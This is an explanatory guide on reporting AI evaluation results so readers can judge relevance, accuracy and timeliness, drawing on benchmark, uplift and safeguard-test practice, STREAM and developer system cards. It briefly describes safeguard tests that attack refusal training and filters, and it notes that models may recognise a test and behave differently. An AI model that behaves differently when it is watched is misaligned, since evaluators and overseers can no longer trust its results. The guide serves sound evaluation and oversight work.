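# How to report AI evaluation results so that readers can judge their relevance, accuracy and timeliness

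## What an evaluation report is for, and what makes one good

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do, or of how safely it behaves. An evaluation report is any document that presents the results to people who did not run the test. It may be the document a developer publishes with a new model, a study by an independent laboratory, or a page on a government institute's website. Its readers are deciding whether to buy, release, restrict or worry about a system, and they usually cannot repeat the test themselves.

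In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models. The best models scored roughly 67% on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Readers need more than that number to judge the result. It helps to know that experts selected the test's 600 questions, and that the questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could serve a good purpose or a harmful one. To tell whether 67% is high, readers also need to know what a chemist would score, or a student with a search engine, and whether the models got the other third wrong or refused to answer. Scale tested about 30 models, so readers need to know which ones, in which versions and in which month. A drug developer would welcome a high score, but an official who worries about chemical weapons would not.

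### The kinds of evaluation

DualChem is a question benchmark, which means that testers put a fixed set of questions to a model and a grader (a person, a program or another model) marks the answers. Some benchmarks are multiple choice. Others have open-ended questions, which the grader marks using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Benchmarks with automatic marking are easy to run at scale and apply the same standard to every model. The July 2026 *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes their drawback as a selection pressure, in which evaluators drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark and away from the ones they care about.

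In an agent task, the model works through a job in many steps. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and a grader checks what the model achieved. For example, ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a software vulnerability that testers give it. Agent tasks resemble real work more than exam questions do, but more things can distort their results, such as a poorly designed harness that makes a capable model look weak.

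A human uplift study measures the difference between a group that does a task with the model's help and a group that does it with whatever people would otherwise use, such as an internet search. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes these studies from capability evaluation because they treat the model's help as an intervention and measure its effect on human subjects. The two kinds of study are easy to confuse. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that her team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model, but a score on questions put to a model supports a claim about novices only indirectly. A model may know the right answer but explain it in a way that a beginner cannot follow.

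In a safeguard test the testers attack the protections: the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop harmful use. This matters for reading the other kinds of result too. Developers frequently give US government evaluators versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports. A score from such a version is evidence of what the model can do. It leaves open what a member of the public could get out of the released product. (There are further kinds, among them propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.)

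### Who reports and who reads

Developers report on their own models, mostly in a model report, also called a system card or model card. Third-party evaluators report on models they did not develop. Government institutes do the same, but with a public mandate and sometimes with access that nobody else has. The two mentioned most often here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards. It has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its guidance and evaluations from the first half of 2026 carry the old name. Companies and government institutes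 also work together, as when a private company developed the DualChem benchmark in partnership with US CAISI.

Evaluation reports have a more varied group of readers than writers. US CAISI invited comments on its draft guidance from business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators as users of these reports. Regulators and legislators also read them, as do journalists, who report the results to the public. Few of these readers can tell from a table of scores whether the evaluator used a sensible prompt. Carro and colleagues warn that, without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. Selective reporting is probably the hardest of these problems for an outsider to detect, because every figure in the report may be correct.

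### Relevance, accuracy and timeliness

How useful a result is to a reader depends on its relevance, accuracy and timeliness. Relevance is how far the result bears on the reader's question or decision. Accuracy is how close the reported result is to the truth. A result is timely if it arrives before the decision it should inform and still describes the system in use.

AI papers commonly use "accuracy" to mean the share of test items that a model answers correctly. Here it means that the reported score is correct, whether the score is high or low. A reported score of 40% is accurate if the model really does get 40% of the items right.

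European Union law on official statistics already defines all three terms. Relevance is how well statistics meet users' current and potential needs, accuracy is how close estimates are to the unknown true values, and timeliness is the time between an event and the availability of information about it. The European Statistics Code of Practice, which dates from 2005, has 16 principles aimed at making statistics relevant, timely and accurate, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics*. Statisticians do not treat the three qualities as fully separate, and Lithuania's State Data Agency notes in its explanation of the Code that statistics must come out on time to stay relevant.

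Accountants put the qualities in an order. The Conceptual Framework of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), the body that writes the accounting rules for listed companies in much of the world, has two fundamental qualities: relevance and faithful representation. A faithful representation is complete, neutral and free from error, so it covers roughly the ground of accuracy. Timeliness sits a rank lower, among qualities that make good information more useful. On this view speed cannot rescue figures that are irrelevant or that misdescribe the business. (Whether AI evaluators should accept the same order when the qualities conflict is a harder question.)

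Much of this also applies to AI evaluation. In both fields, relevance depends on what the reader needs, so an evaluator cannot judge it from the test alone. The truth is also unknown in both, so a report has to give reasons to believe its number. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* (2009) requires the cost of producing statistics to be in proportion to the importance of the results. Likewise, a small firm choosing a chatbot does not need the testing that a possible weapons risk requires.

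Other parts fit AI evaluations badly. An unemployment rate has an agreed definition, so an estimate can be close to the true value, but "ability at chemistry" has no such definition. The same model can also score differently with another prompt, more time to reason or a different computing provider. Evaluators call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation", and a score's accuracy can only be judged relative to the elicitation used. Survey respondents sometimes answer untruthfully, but few know the questions in advance. An AI model may have seen the test questions during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

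AI evaluation results also age differently from official statistics. An unemployment figure for March stays correct for that month, and economists will want it for decades, but once a developer updates a model, a correct score for the old version may mislead anyone who uses the new one. The definition of timeliness for AI therefore needs its second half, which the statistical definition lacks.

The European Union regulation requires statistics offices to be independent, choosing their methods and the timing of publication free from political and interest-group pressure. An AI developer that tests its own product doesn't have this independence. Its reports are more like company accounts, because companies also report on themselves. But auditors check company accounts against a common standard, and AI reporting has no equally settled system of checks and standards.

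### How each quality can fail alone

Suppose an insurer must decide by 1 March whether a model, now in version 3, may draft replies to customers' letters in Polish. Version 3 answers about 78 letters in 100 correctly, though nobody knows this yet.

On 20 February, the insurer receives a report that version 3 scored 91% on an English-language multiple-choice exam in insurance law. The score is accurate and timely but not relevant, so the insurer still has little idea whether the replies will be good. This problem is common. NIST observes that claims about a model's capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning, often do not match the construct (the ability under test) that the benchmark measures.

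A report can be relevant and timely but still inaccurate. Suppose the evaluator now uses 500 real letters in Polish, and the report again arrives on 20 February with a score of 91%. The grader, another AI model, has passed replies that cite clauses missing from the policy. When the insurer's staff reread the replies, they find that 78% are right.

Finally, suppose the staff mark the same letters properly from the start, and the report gives 78%. The work is sound, but the insurer can't use the report if it comes out on 20 March, after the insurer has signed the contract, or if it comes out in February but describes version 2, which the supplier has already replaced.

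Some of these faults are easier for an outsider to notice than others. Anyone can spot the late report if it gives a date and a version number, and the irrelevant one if it plainly describes the exam. But readers can detect the faulty grading only if the evaluator checked a sample by hand and published the results.

### The guidance so far

Written guidance on AI evaluation is recent and still incomplete. The broadest agreement comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. The members met in San Diego in 2025 and agreed that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and refer to that aim in the report. They also agreed that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well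 enough for others to replicate the results, and include estimates of uncertainty. UK AISI published these points in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Two of the agreed points concern the layout of a report. First, evaluators should describe each evaluation and its elicitation separately. A single verdict such as "moderate cyber capability" may rest on a question benchmark, two agent tasks and a safeguard test, each with its own settings, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell which of them it mostly depends on. Second, non-specialists should be able to understand the headline findings, and the report should still include the technical detail for those who want it. Both points seem right, but they rest on the judgement of experienced institutes. The network cites no trial in which readers drew better conclusions from reports written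 this way.

The members did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They regard templates as an effective aid to transparency, and a strict template would make reports easy to compare. But a template that suits a 600-question benchmark has no obvious place to describe the control group of an uplift study, and one flexible enough for both may let writers leave out anything awkward. The question seems to have stayed open. In July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed three new posts by member institutes on the open questions, but these covered testing whole systems, what information to share, and what to prioritise when resources are short, not templates.

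The International Network completed its first best-practice document around the time of the same July meeting in Seoul. The document advises third-party evaluators on choosing existing tests, elicitation, record-keeping and debugging. It covers only automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and excludes agent tasks, uplift studies and safeguard tests, so it fully covers only one of the four kinds described above. It also excludes the interpretation of results, though it gives some brief advice on reporting. For example, it says evaluators should give confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, and should mention any sign that the model recognised the test.

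NIST AI 800-2, on which the network's document builds, goes further on this point. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft from US CAISI, open for comment until 31 March. The draft has a glossary and three parts, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The network's document has no counterpart to the third part. Like that document, the draft is limited to automated benchmarks, and its main audience is technical staff. In a comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, Princeton researchers argued that the share of correct answers is not enough as an objective and urged NIST to give reliability equal standing.

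NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The network's document of July 2026 linked to the initial public version, and there was no sign of a final one by late November, so an evaluator who claims to follow it is following voluntary guidance that may still change. NIST has meanwhile turned to other kinds of evaluation. In August 2026 NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems, and in November it released a first draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

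## State the question and the decision the result should inform

Readers can check whether a result is relevant only if they know what question the evaluators set out to answer. Members of the International Network agreed that evaluators should state their aim. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA, the network's French institute, also advises evaluators to be clear about which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step.

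### What to write

The insurer in the earlier example could open its evaluation report like this:

> The insurer's head of customer service will decide by 1 March whether version 3 of the tool may draft replies to customers' letters in Polish. The test measures how often a draft is correct under the customer's insurance policy. Ordinary claims staff will use the tool and will read each draft before sending it. The test covers the supplier's whole product, with its document search and filters switched on. The insurer will reject the tool if fewer than 85% of drafts are correct, or if any draft promises a payment that the policy excludes. It set these limits on 10 January, before the first test.

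Readers at a hospital or a bank can tell from the opening sentence that the insurer had a different decision in mind from theirs. The next sentence states what was measured, "correct under the policy". This excludes tone, speed and good Polish style, so nobody should cite the result as evidence about those.

The sentence about claims staff gives the context of use, which determines how hard the evaluators should try to get good answers out of the model. In the network's consensus points, UK AISI distinguishes testing a model's best-case performance from testing it under expected real-world use. The insurer's evaluators should write the kind of requests that claims staff would ordinarily type. If the concern is an attacker using the model, evaluators should refine their prompts for as long as an attacker might, because a score from casual prompting would understate the danger.

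The limits need a reason as well as a date. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AISI, 2026) suggests two ways to set them. Some failures, such as promising a payment the policy excludes, are unacceptable however good the other results are. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. If the insurer's staff get 85% of letters right without the tool, 85% is a sensible minimum. Version 3 gets about 78% right, so the answer is no. Recording when the minimum was set makes it hard to argue afterwards that 78% was always good enough.

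Decision-makers don't usually think in constructs, so someone has to translate their concerns into constructs for an evaluation. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose a procedure that starts with interviews and workshops. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. The question "is this tool creating rework for my staff?" is translated into the construct of productivity, and the fear that staff will lose critical skills into over-reliance. The evaluators then write down how the software could bring about each outcome. For instance, a busy recruiter might take the names at the top of the list, so the order of the list could affect who gets the job. Evaluators can't see that in the model's outputs and would have to watch recruiters at work. Because the rail case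 is an illustration rather than a trial, it doesn't show whether organisations that follow the procedure make better decisions.

Some evaluations are not meant to inform one particular decision. A public benchmark may serve thousands of readers, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts comparing models as a purpose in itself. The evaluators can then state what kind of choice the comparison is meant to help with and any obvious use it is unsuitable for.

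### Model alone or whole product

A product built on a model may also include document search, filters, memory and tools. The same weakness in a model can cause different harm depending on the product. In Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous system may process the wrong refund. Singapore AISI therefore advises evaluators to access the product as its users do, with the same tools and filters, and to use realistic material. For a system that writes medical notes, that means summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions.

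These tests are harder to compare because each result depends heavily on its setting. The network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems but have not settled how. One pilot, NIST's ARIA 0.1, combined model testing, adversarial testing and field testing, and used both expert judgements and the impressions of the people who tried the systems (NIST, 2025). For now, a report on a product is probably best read as evidence about that product in the setting where it was tested.

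A model's name may not identify what the evaluators tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms, and the Fable form has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone reporting a biology score should therefore say which form was tested. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Readers can then see whether the safeguards work and how much risk would remain if they failed.

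### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. But a model may get a question wrong because it misreads the problem or makes an arithmetic error, or get it right because the question was in its training data.

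One way to check whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to is to compare its scores with those from other tests. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that score well on one should tend to score well on the others, which psychologists call convergent validity. The scores should also correlate less with those from unrelated tests, which is called discriminant validity. If a "reasoning" test ranks models exactly as a vocabulary test does, it may be measuring the models' general quality or size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats convergent and discriminant validity together as the core of construct validity.

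A report should also state how the test relates to the claim. Under the network's best-practice document, evaluators record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is conceptually related to the objective, or predicts an outcome. For the insurer, marking drafts of real replies in Polish is a direct measure, and it needs evidence that the letters cover the usual range. An exam in insurance law is only conceptually related, so the insurer would need experts to explain why exam knowledge should carry over to letters. "The tool will reduce complaints" is a prediction, which needs evidence that higher scores have gone with fewer complaints in the past.

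*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of how benchmark developers handle these matters. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 articles, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same set of questions about every one.

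Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half the articles (53.4%) gave evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

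These figures describe only what researchers wrote down, so a benchmark may be valid even if its developers never argued that it was. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed. When a second reviewer repeated the work on 46 papers, average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues searched conference papers and may have missed tests that companies release themselves, so the percentages do not apply directly to model reports.

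Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, from defining the phenomenon to analysing the model's errors, and provide a checklist. They suggest printing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. The network's official advice, published in 2026, already repeats several of the items almost word for word.

### From a biology score to a claim about risk

Suppose a model scores 45% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The evaluators can report that the model answered 45% of the questions correctly under the stated settings, about twice the experts' average, but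 they would need further evidence for any larger claim.

The claim "the model knows this" means that the score comes from knowledge of the subject. To support it, evaluators should look for signs that the questions leaked into the training data and check whether the score holds when they reword the questions. They also need to show that the questions cover the knowledge in the claim. Ho and Berg consider this test more informative than two other common ones, the WMDP benchmark, which resembles a textbook quiz, and a part of LAB-Bench in which the model has to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear what success on the LAB-Bench task means.

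"It helps a novice" is a claim about people, so it needs evidence from a human uplift study. A beginner has to know what to ask, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand, and some laboratory skill comes only with practice. SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, warns in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that such a study can miss a real effect if it is too small or too short, or if the control group ends up using AI through everyday software. SecureBio puts the cost of a good study in the millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark, and regards only one trial so far, by Active Site, as large enough. Developers have also run cheaper trials in which participants produce only text. These can support the smaller claim that "it helps a novice write a better plan".

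Whether a model raises risk depends on facts outside the model and the trial. Somebody must want to cause harm, obtain a laboratory and materials, and avoid notice. That person must also be unlikely to succeed without the model and able to get past the released product's safeguards. Sceptics say suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire in secret, while others reply that many people already have access to one. No set of test questions can settle this. Even after an attack, SecureBio expects it would be hard to prove that AI had made the difference. A claim about risk will rest partly on estimates, so readers need to see the assumptions behind them.

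Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model fails a test even after evaluators have tried hard to bring out what it knows, it probably can't teach the subject to anyone. This is called rule-out evidence. A high score means the model could be dangerous but doesn't prove that it is. Rule-out evidence disappears as models improve, and Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models were already scoring near the top of most public biology benchmarks.

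A developer should state beforehand whether it will restrict a model unless tests rule a danger out, or release it unless tests show the danger. A score of 45% leads to restrictions under the first rule but may lead to release under the second. Anthropic applied the first rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, adding protections because it could not clearly rule the danger out. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, although they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon.

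### Do developers show how results support their conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on biological and cyber dangers. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining how it got from the scores to that judgement. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its threshold of concern but mostly did not explain what the thresholds for individual tests meant. He wrote that none of the three companies made clear what result would have changed its conclusion.

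Developers may be underestimating their models. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures are valid, but they describe different uses of the model. The higher one is more relevant to someone who can run the model repeatedly and keep the best output.

No identified developer replied in the discussion beneath Stein-Perlman's post. One reader partly defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so models do better on them than in real work. But the reader couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic treated one of its models as possibly dangerous and the other as not. Secrecy is a better defence, since details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Ho and Berg partly accept this, but point out that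 developers also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compared recent model reports with the reporting standard STREAM, also recommended more transparency.

The argument had already shifted by August 2025. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Their case for safety now rested on safeguards. The developers no longer had to explain away high scores, but they had to show that the safeguards worked. He found decent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that their safeguards worked against misuse through their own services, and very little evidence from Google DeepMind.

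In 2026 some reports have come closer to what he asked for. In August OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in an upcoming model. It had first published the framework it was applying in December 2023, well before models came near that level. In September OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra confirmed that the model met the threshold. It explained in plain words that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, and that OpenAI had strengthened its protections as a result. Readers can see the threshold, the finding and the action that followed, although getting from the scores to the finding still takes some expert judgement.

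Anthropic has relied more on comparing models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one, Mythos, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. The reasoning in the May card is clear enough for readers to check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the comparison works only if Opus 4.8 is no better than Mythos in any relevant respect, but Opus 4.8 did better on two chemical and biological tests, results that Anthropic discounted. Anthropic had also rewritten one of its weapons thresholds, which gave it another reason to run new tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison for that model but complains that the model is now too capable for the autonomy tests, so that the conclusion about autonomy rests on impressions.

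So Stein-Perlman's criticism still applies, but less broadly. These developers now state their conclusions and reasons more plainly. The step from scores to conclusion is the weak point, since it often rests on expert judgement or on the model's similarity to an earlier one.

### Does every evaluation need a risk model?

A risk model is a theory of how the thing under test could lead to real-world harm. The biology example used a simple one, in which a novice gets advice, makes a pathogen and releases it. The International Network's members left open whether evaluators should always have a risk model. Supporters say that risk models focus evaluations on concrete scenarios rather than abstract abilities. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes this side for biology, calling for more precise models of the threat and warning against requiring assessments that lack theoretical validity.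 The objection from the network's discussions is that many evaluations, such as a run of a public benchmark, do not measure risk.

Both sides seem right about different reports. An evaluator who compares models at translation doesn't need a theory of harm. But anyone who writes that a model is "safe", "dangerous" or "below the threshold" is relying on one, and readers can't assess the conclusion without it. The network's members came close to this position in 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In a joint statement, they wanted risk assessments to inform protective measures directly, for example by estimating risk against stated criteria, but they didn't ask the same of every test.

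An evaluator may intend a dual-use test such as DualChem to measure only chemistry, but some readers will take the score as a measure of weapons risk. The evaluator could help them by stating in one sentence that the test does not measure that risk. SecureBio observes that a risk model can also be too narrow, so that a study of novices may not persuade an official who worries about people who already have some training.

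### How to spot a missing purpose

The most common sign that a report lacks a clear question is a score with no stated use. Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, for US CAISI, that many evaluations do not state precisely what the evaluators measured. Without that information, people can use a score to support almost any claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) describes companies testing systems on narrow tasks and then making sweeping claims about the systems' abilities.

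A threshold that appears only after the result is harder to notice, so readers can look for its date and for an earlier document that contains it. Many developers could set thresholds in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A threshold set early also has to make sense. For one bioweapons trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the level of concern at five times a baseline score of 25%. As Ho and Berg point out, that comes to 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%.

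A change in how a developer treats a test is another warning sign. Anthropic said that its LAB-Bench evaluation could no longer rule out danger for Claude Sonnet 3.7 because the model scored too close to the top. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic did not mention this for Claude 4. Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a test or threshold, but they should give the old and new versions, explain the change, and report the result against both.

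## Record what was tested, what is held back and who is behind the result

Readers need to know how the evaluators tried to answer their question, as well as what the question was. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts the model's instructions, settings, tools and safeguards as part of the system being tested, so evaluators should record them all.

For the insurer's test of Polish letters, the record could look like this:

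| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 3 of the supplier's tool, build 3.0.4, the same build that customers receive. Test dates: 8–12 February. |
| Safeguards | All on. The tool refused 6 letters, and the graders counted these as wrong. |
| Prompt | One instruction in Polish. Two claims handlers wrote it and tried it out on 40 practice letters. Full text in the appendix. |
| Harness and tools | The supplier's own product, with search over the insurer's policy documents and no web access. |
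| Computing budget | The supplier's default setting, up to 60 seconds per draft. |
| Attempts | One draft per letter. |
| Test items | 500 letters, a random sample of the 9,200 that arrived from October to December. The supplier had not seen them. |
| Grader | Three experienced claims handlers with a one-page rubric. Two marked each draft and the third settled disagreements. They did not know which replies came from the tool. |
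| Check on the grader | The first two handlers agreed on 92% of drafts. |
| Human baseline | Eight other claims staff answered a random 200 of the same letters without the tool, at their normal pace. They got 85% right. |
| Score | 390 of 500 drafts correct (78%). |
| Held back | The letters, which contain customers' details. |
| Funding and ties | The insurer paid for the test. The supplier read the draft report and corrected one build number. No grader has worked for the supplier. |

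### What each entry tells a reader

The version matters because a developer may test one version of a model and release another. Evaluators often work with a snapshot, a frozen copy of the model at one stage of its training. An early snapshot may be weaker than the finished model, so a low score on it is poor evidence that the finished model is harmless.

Evaluators should record which safeguards were on and how the graders treated refusals. If the insurer's graders had left out the 6 refused letters, the score would have been 390 out of 494, or 79%. The difference is small here, but a model may refuse most of the questions on a test about weapons, and a low score is then poor evidence of what it knows. Switching safeguards off doesn't always raise the score, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions two chemical and biological tests in which OpenAI's o1 model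 did better with its safeguards than without them. The extra training that stops a model refusing may also make it slightly worse at the task.

The record should include the prompt and a note on how the testers developed it. The insurer's claims handlers tested their prompt on practice letters. If they had used the 500 test letters, they could have adjusted the wording to suit those letters, and the score would have overstated performance on next month's letters.

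The harness, tools, computing budget and number of attempts determine how much help the model gets. McCaslin's team gives the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding (more supporting software around the model). It reaches 63.7% when the testers also extend the time and length limits and count only the best of five runs. The last step changes two conditions at once, so a reader can't tell whether the longer limits or the extra attempts raised the score. Evaluators who can do another run should change one condition at a time.

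Readers need to know how many test items there were, where they came from and how they were selected. Choosing only the hardest questions from a longer test, for example, will lower the score. Readers also need to know how old the items are, because correct answers can change. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a question about who is currently Prime Minister of Canada. Evaluators should also mention any change to a published test. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the result directly with scores on the original.

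Open-ended answers need a grader, and graders make mistakes. A rubric that is too strict may fail a correct answer for using unexpected units. A model used as a grader may give higher marks to models from its own family. For human graders, the record should give their qualifications, their instructions and whether they knew whose answers they were marking. For an automatic grader, it should give the model, the prompt and a comparison with human marks. In one of STREAM's sample entries, three experts regrade a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 answers.

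Agreement between graders can look better than it is because some of it happens by chance. The insurer's two handlers agreed on 92% of drafts. If each passed 78% of drafts at random, both would pass a draft 61% of the time and both would fail it 5% of the time, so they would agree 66% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics STREAM suggests, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.92 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.77, which is still good.

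Readers need to know who took part in the human baseline, how long they had, what they could look up and what incentive they had to try hard. Bored or hurried participants produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more capable than it is. In STREAM's invented example, the experts get up to eight hours and internet access without AI tools, and are paid $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

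### Why the harness needs a name

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize obtained the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It obtained the higher score with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. These features control what information the model receives at each step. In a long game, the record of earlier moves can grow too large to be useful, so the software may shorten or drop some of it. A model that loses track of a rule it worked out earlier will play badly even if it reasons well.

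ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and made clear that it was not claiming Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities). OpenAI wrote on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score. What changed between the two scores was the harness, the software around the model. The news site The Next Web identified this change in its headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, but the headline seems too strong, since a weak model would presumably still play badly with the same harness.

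In July, ARC Prize had scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, about 33 points below Astra's result on the Standard harness. Switching harnesses raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. Anyone who compared that score with Claude's would credit the model with a gain that came mostly from the harness.

A researcher who wants to compare models under equal conditions needs Astra's 62.7% score. A company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own context management may find the 99.9% score more relevant, if its work resembles the games. Neither reader can judge whether a score is relevant unless the report names the harness used.

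### STREAM

STREAM, which appeared in August 2025, is a standard for how model reports present the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. Its developers include researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion has a minimum level and a fuller level that earns full credit.

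| Category | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability under test and the threat it relates to, including the type of attacker and weapon; whether a score could be strong evidence of danger or safety; one sample question and answer | Why the test suits the threat; which scores would count as evidence, and whether the evaluators chose them beforehand; whether the sample is typical |
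| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number of items; answer format; who wrote the answer key; for open answers, the graders' qualifications or the grading model, their instructions, and whether anyone checked their agreement | How the evaluators chose a subset of items; changes to the original test; quality checks; how graders settled disagreements; an agreement statistic; a sample prompt for an automatic grader |
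| Model elicitation (3) | Versions tested and how they relate to the released model; active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them; prompting, tools and scaffolding | Estimated difference in capability from the released model; effort spent on bypassing safeguards; detailed methods, settings and computing limits |
| Model performance (3) | A suitable summary score; a measure of uncertainty; results under other important conditions, or a statement that there are none | Why this summary score is the right one; number of runs; figures for the other conditions, or a reason for their absence |
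| Baseline performance (5) | The number of people, their qualifications, scores, time and resources; if there is no human baseline, the reason and another comparison | Recruitment; uncertainty in the human scores; differences between the human and AI tests; incentives and time actually spent; the main doubts about any substitute comparison |
| Results interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its effect on decisions; what evidence would have changed it; likely performance in 3–6 months; time available to consider the results before release; whether there were notable doubts or disagreements | How much each test contributed; whether the developer registered its interpretation in advance; reasons for the forecast and when a model may reach a threshold; a rough number of days; how the team dealt with disagreements |

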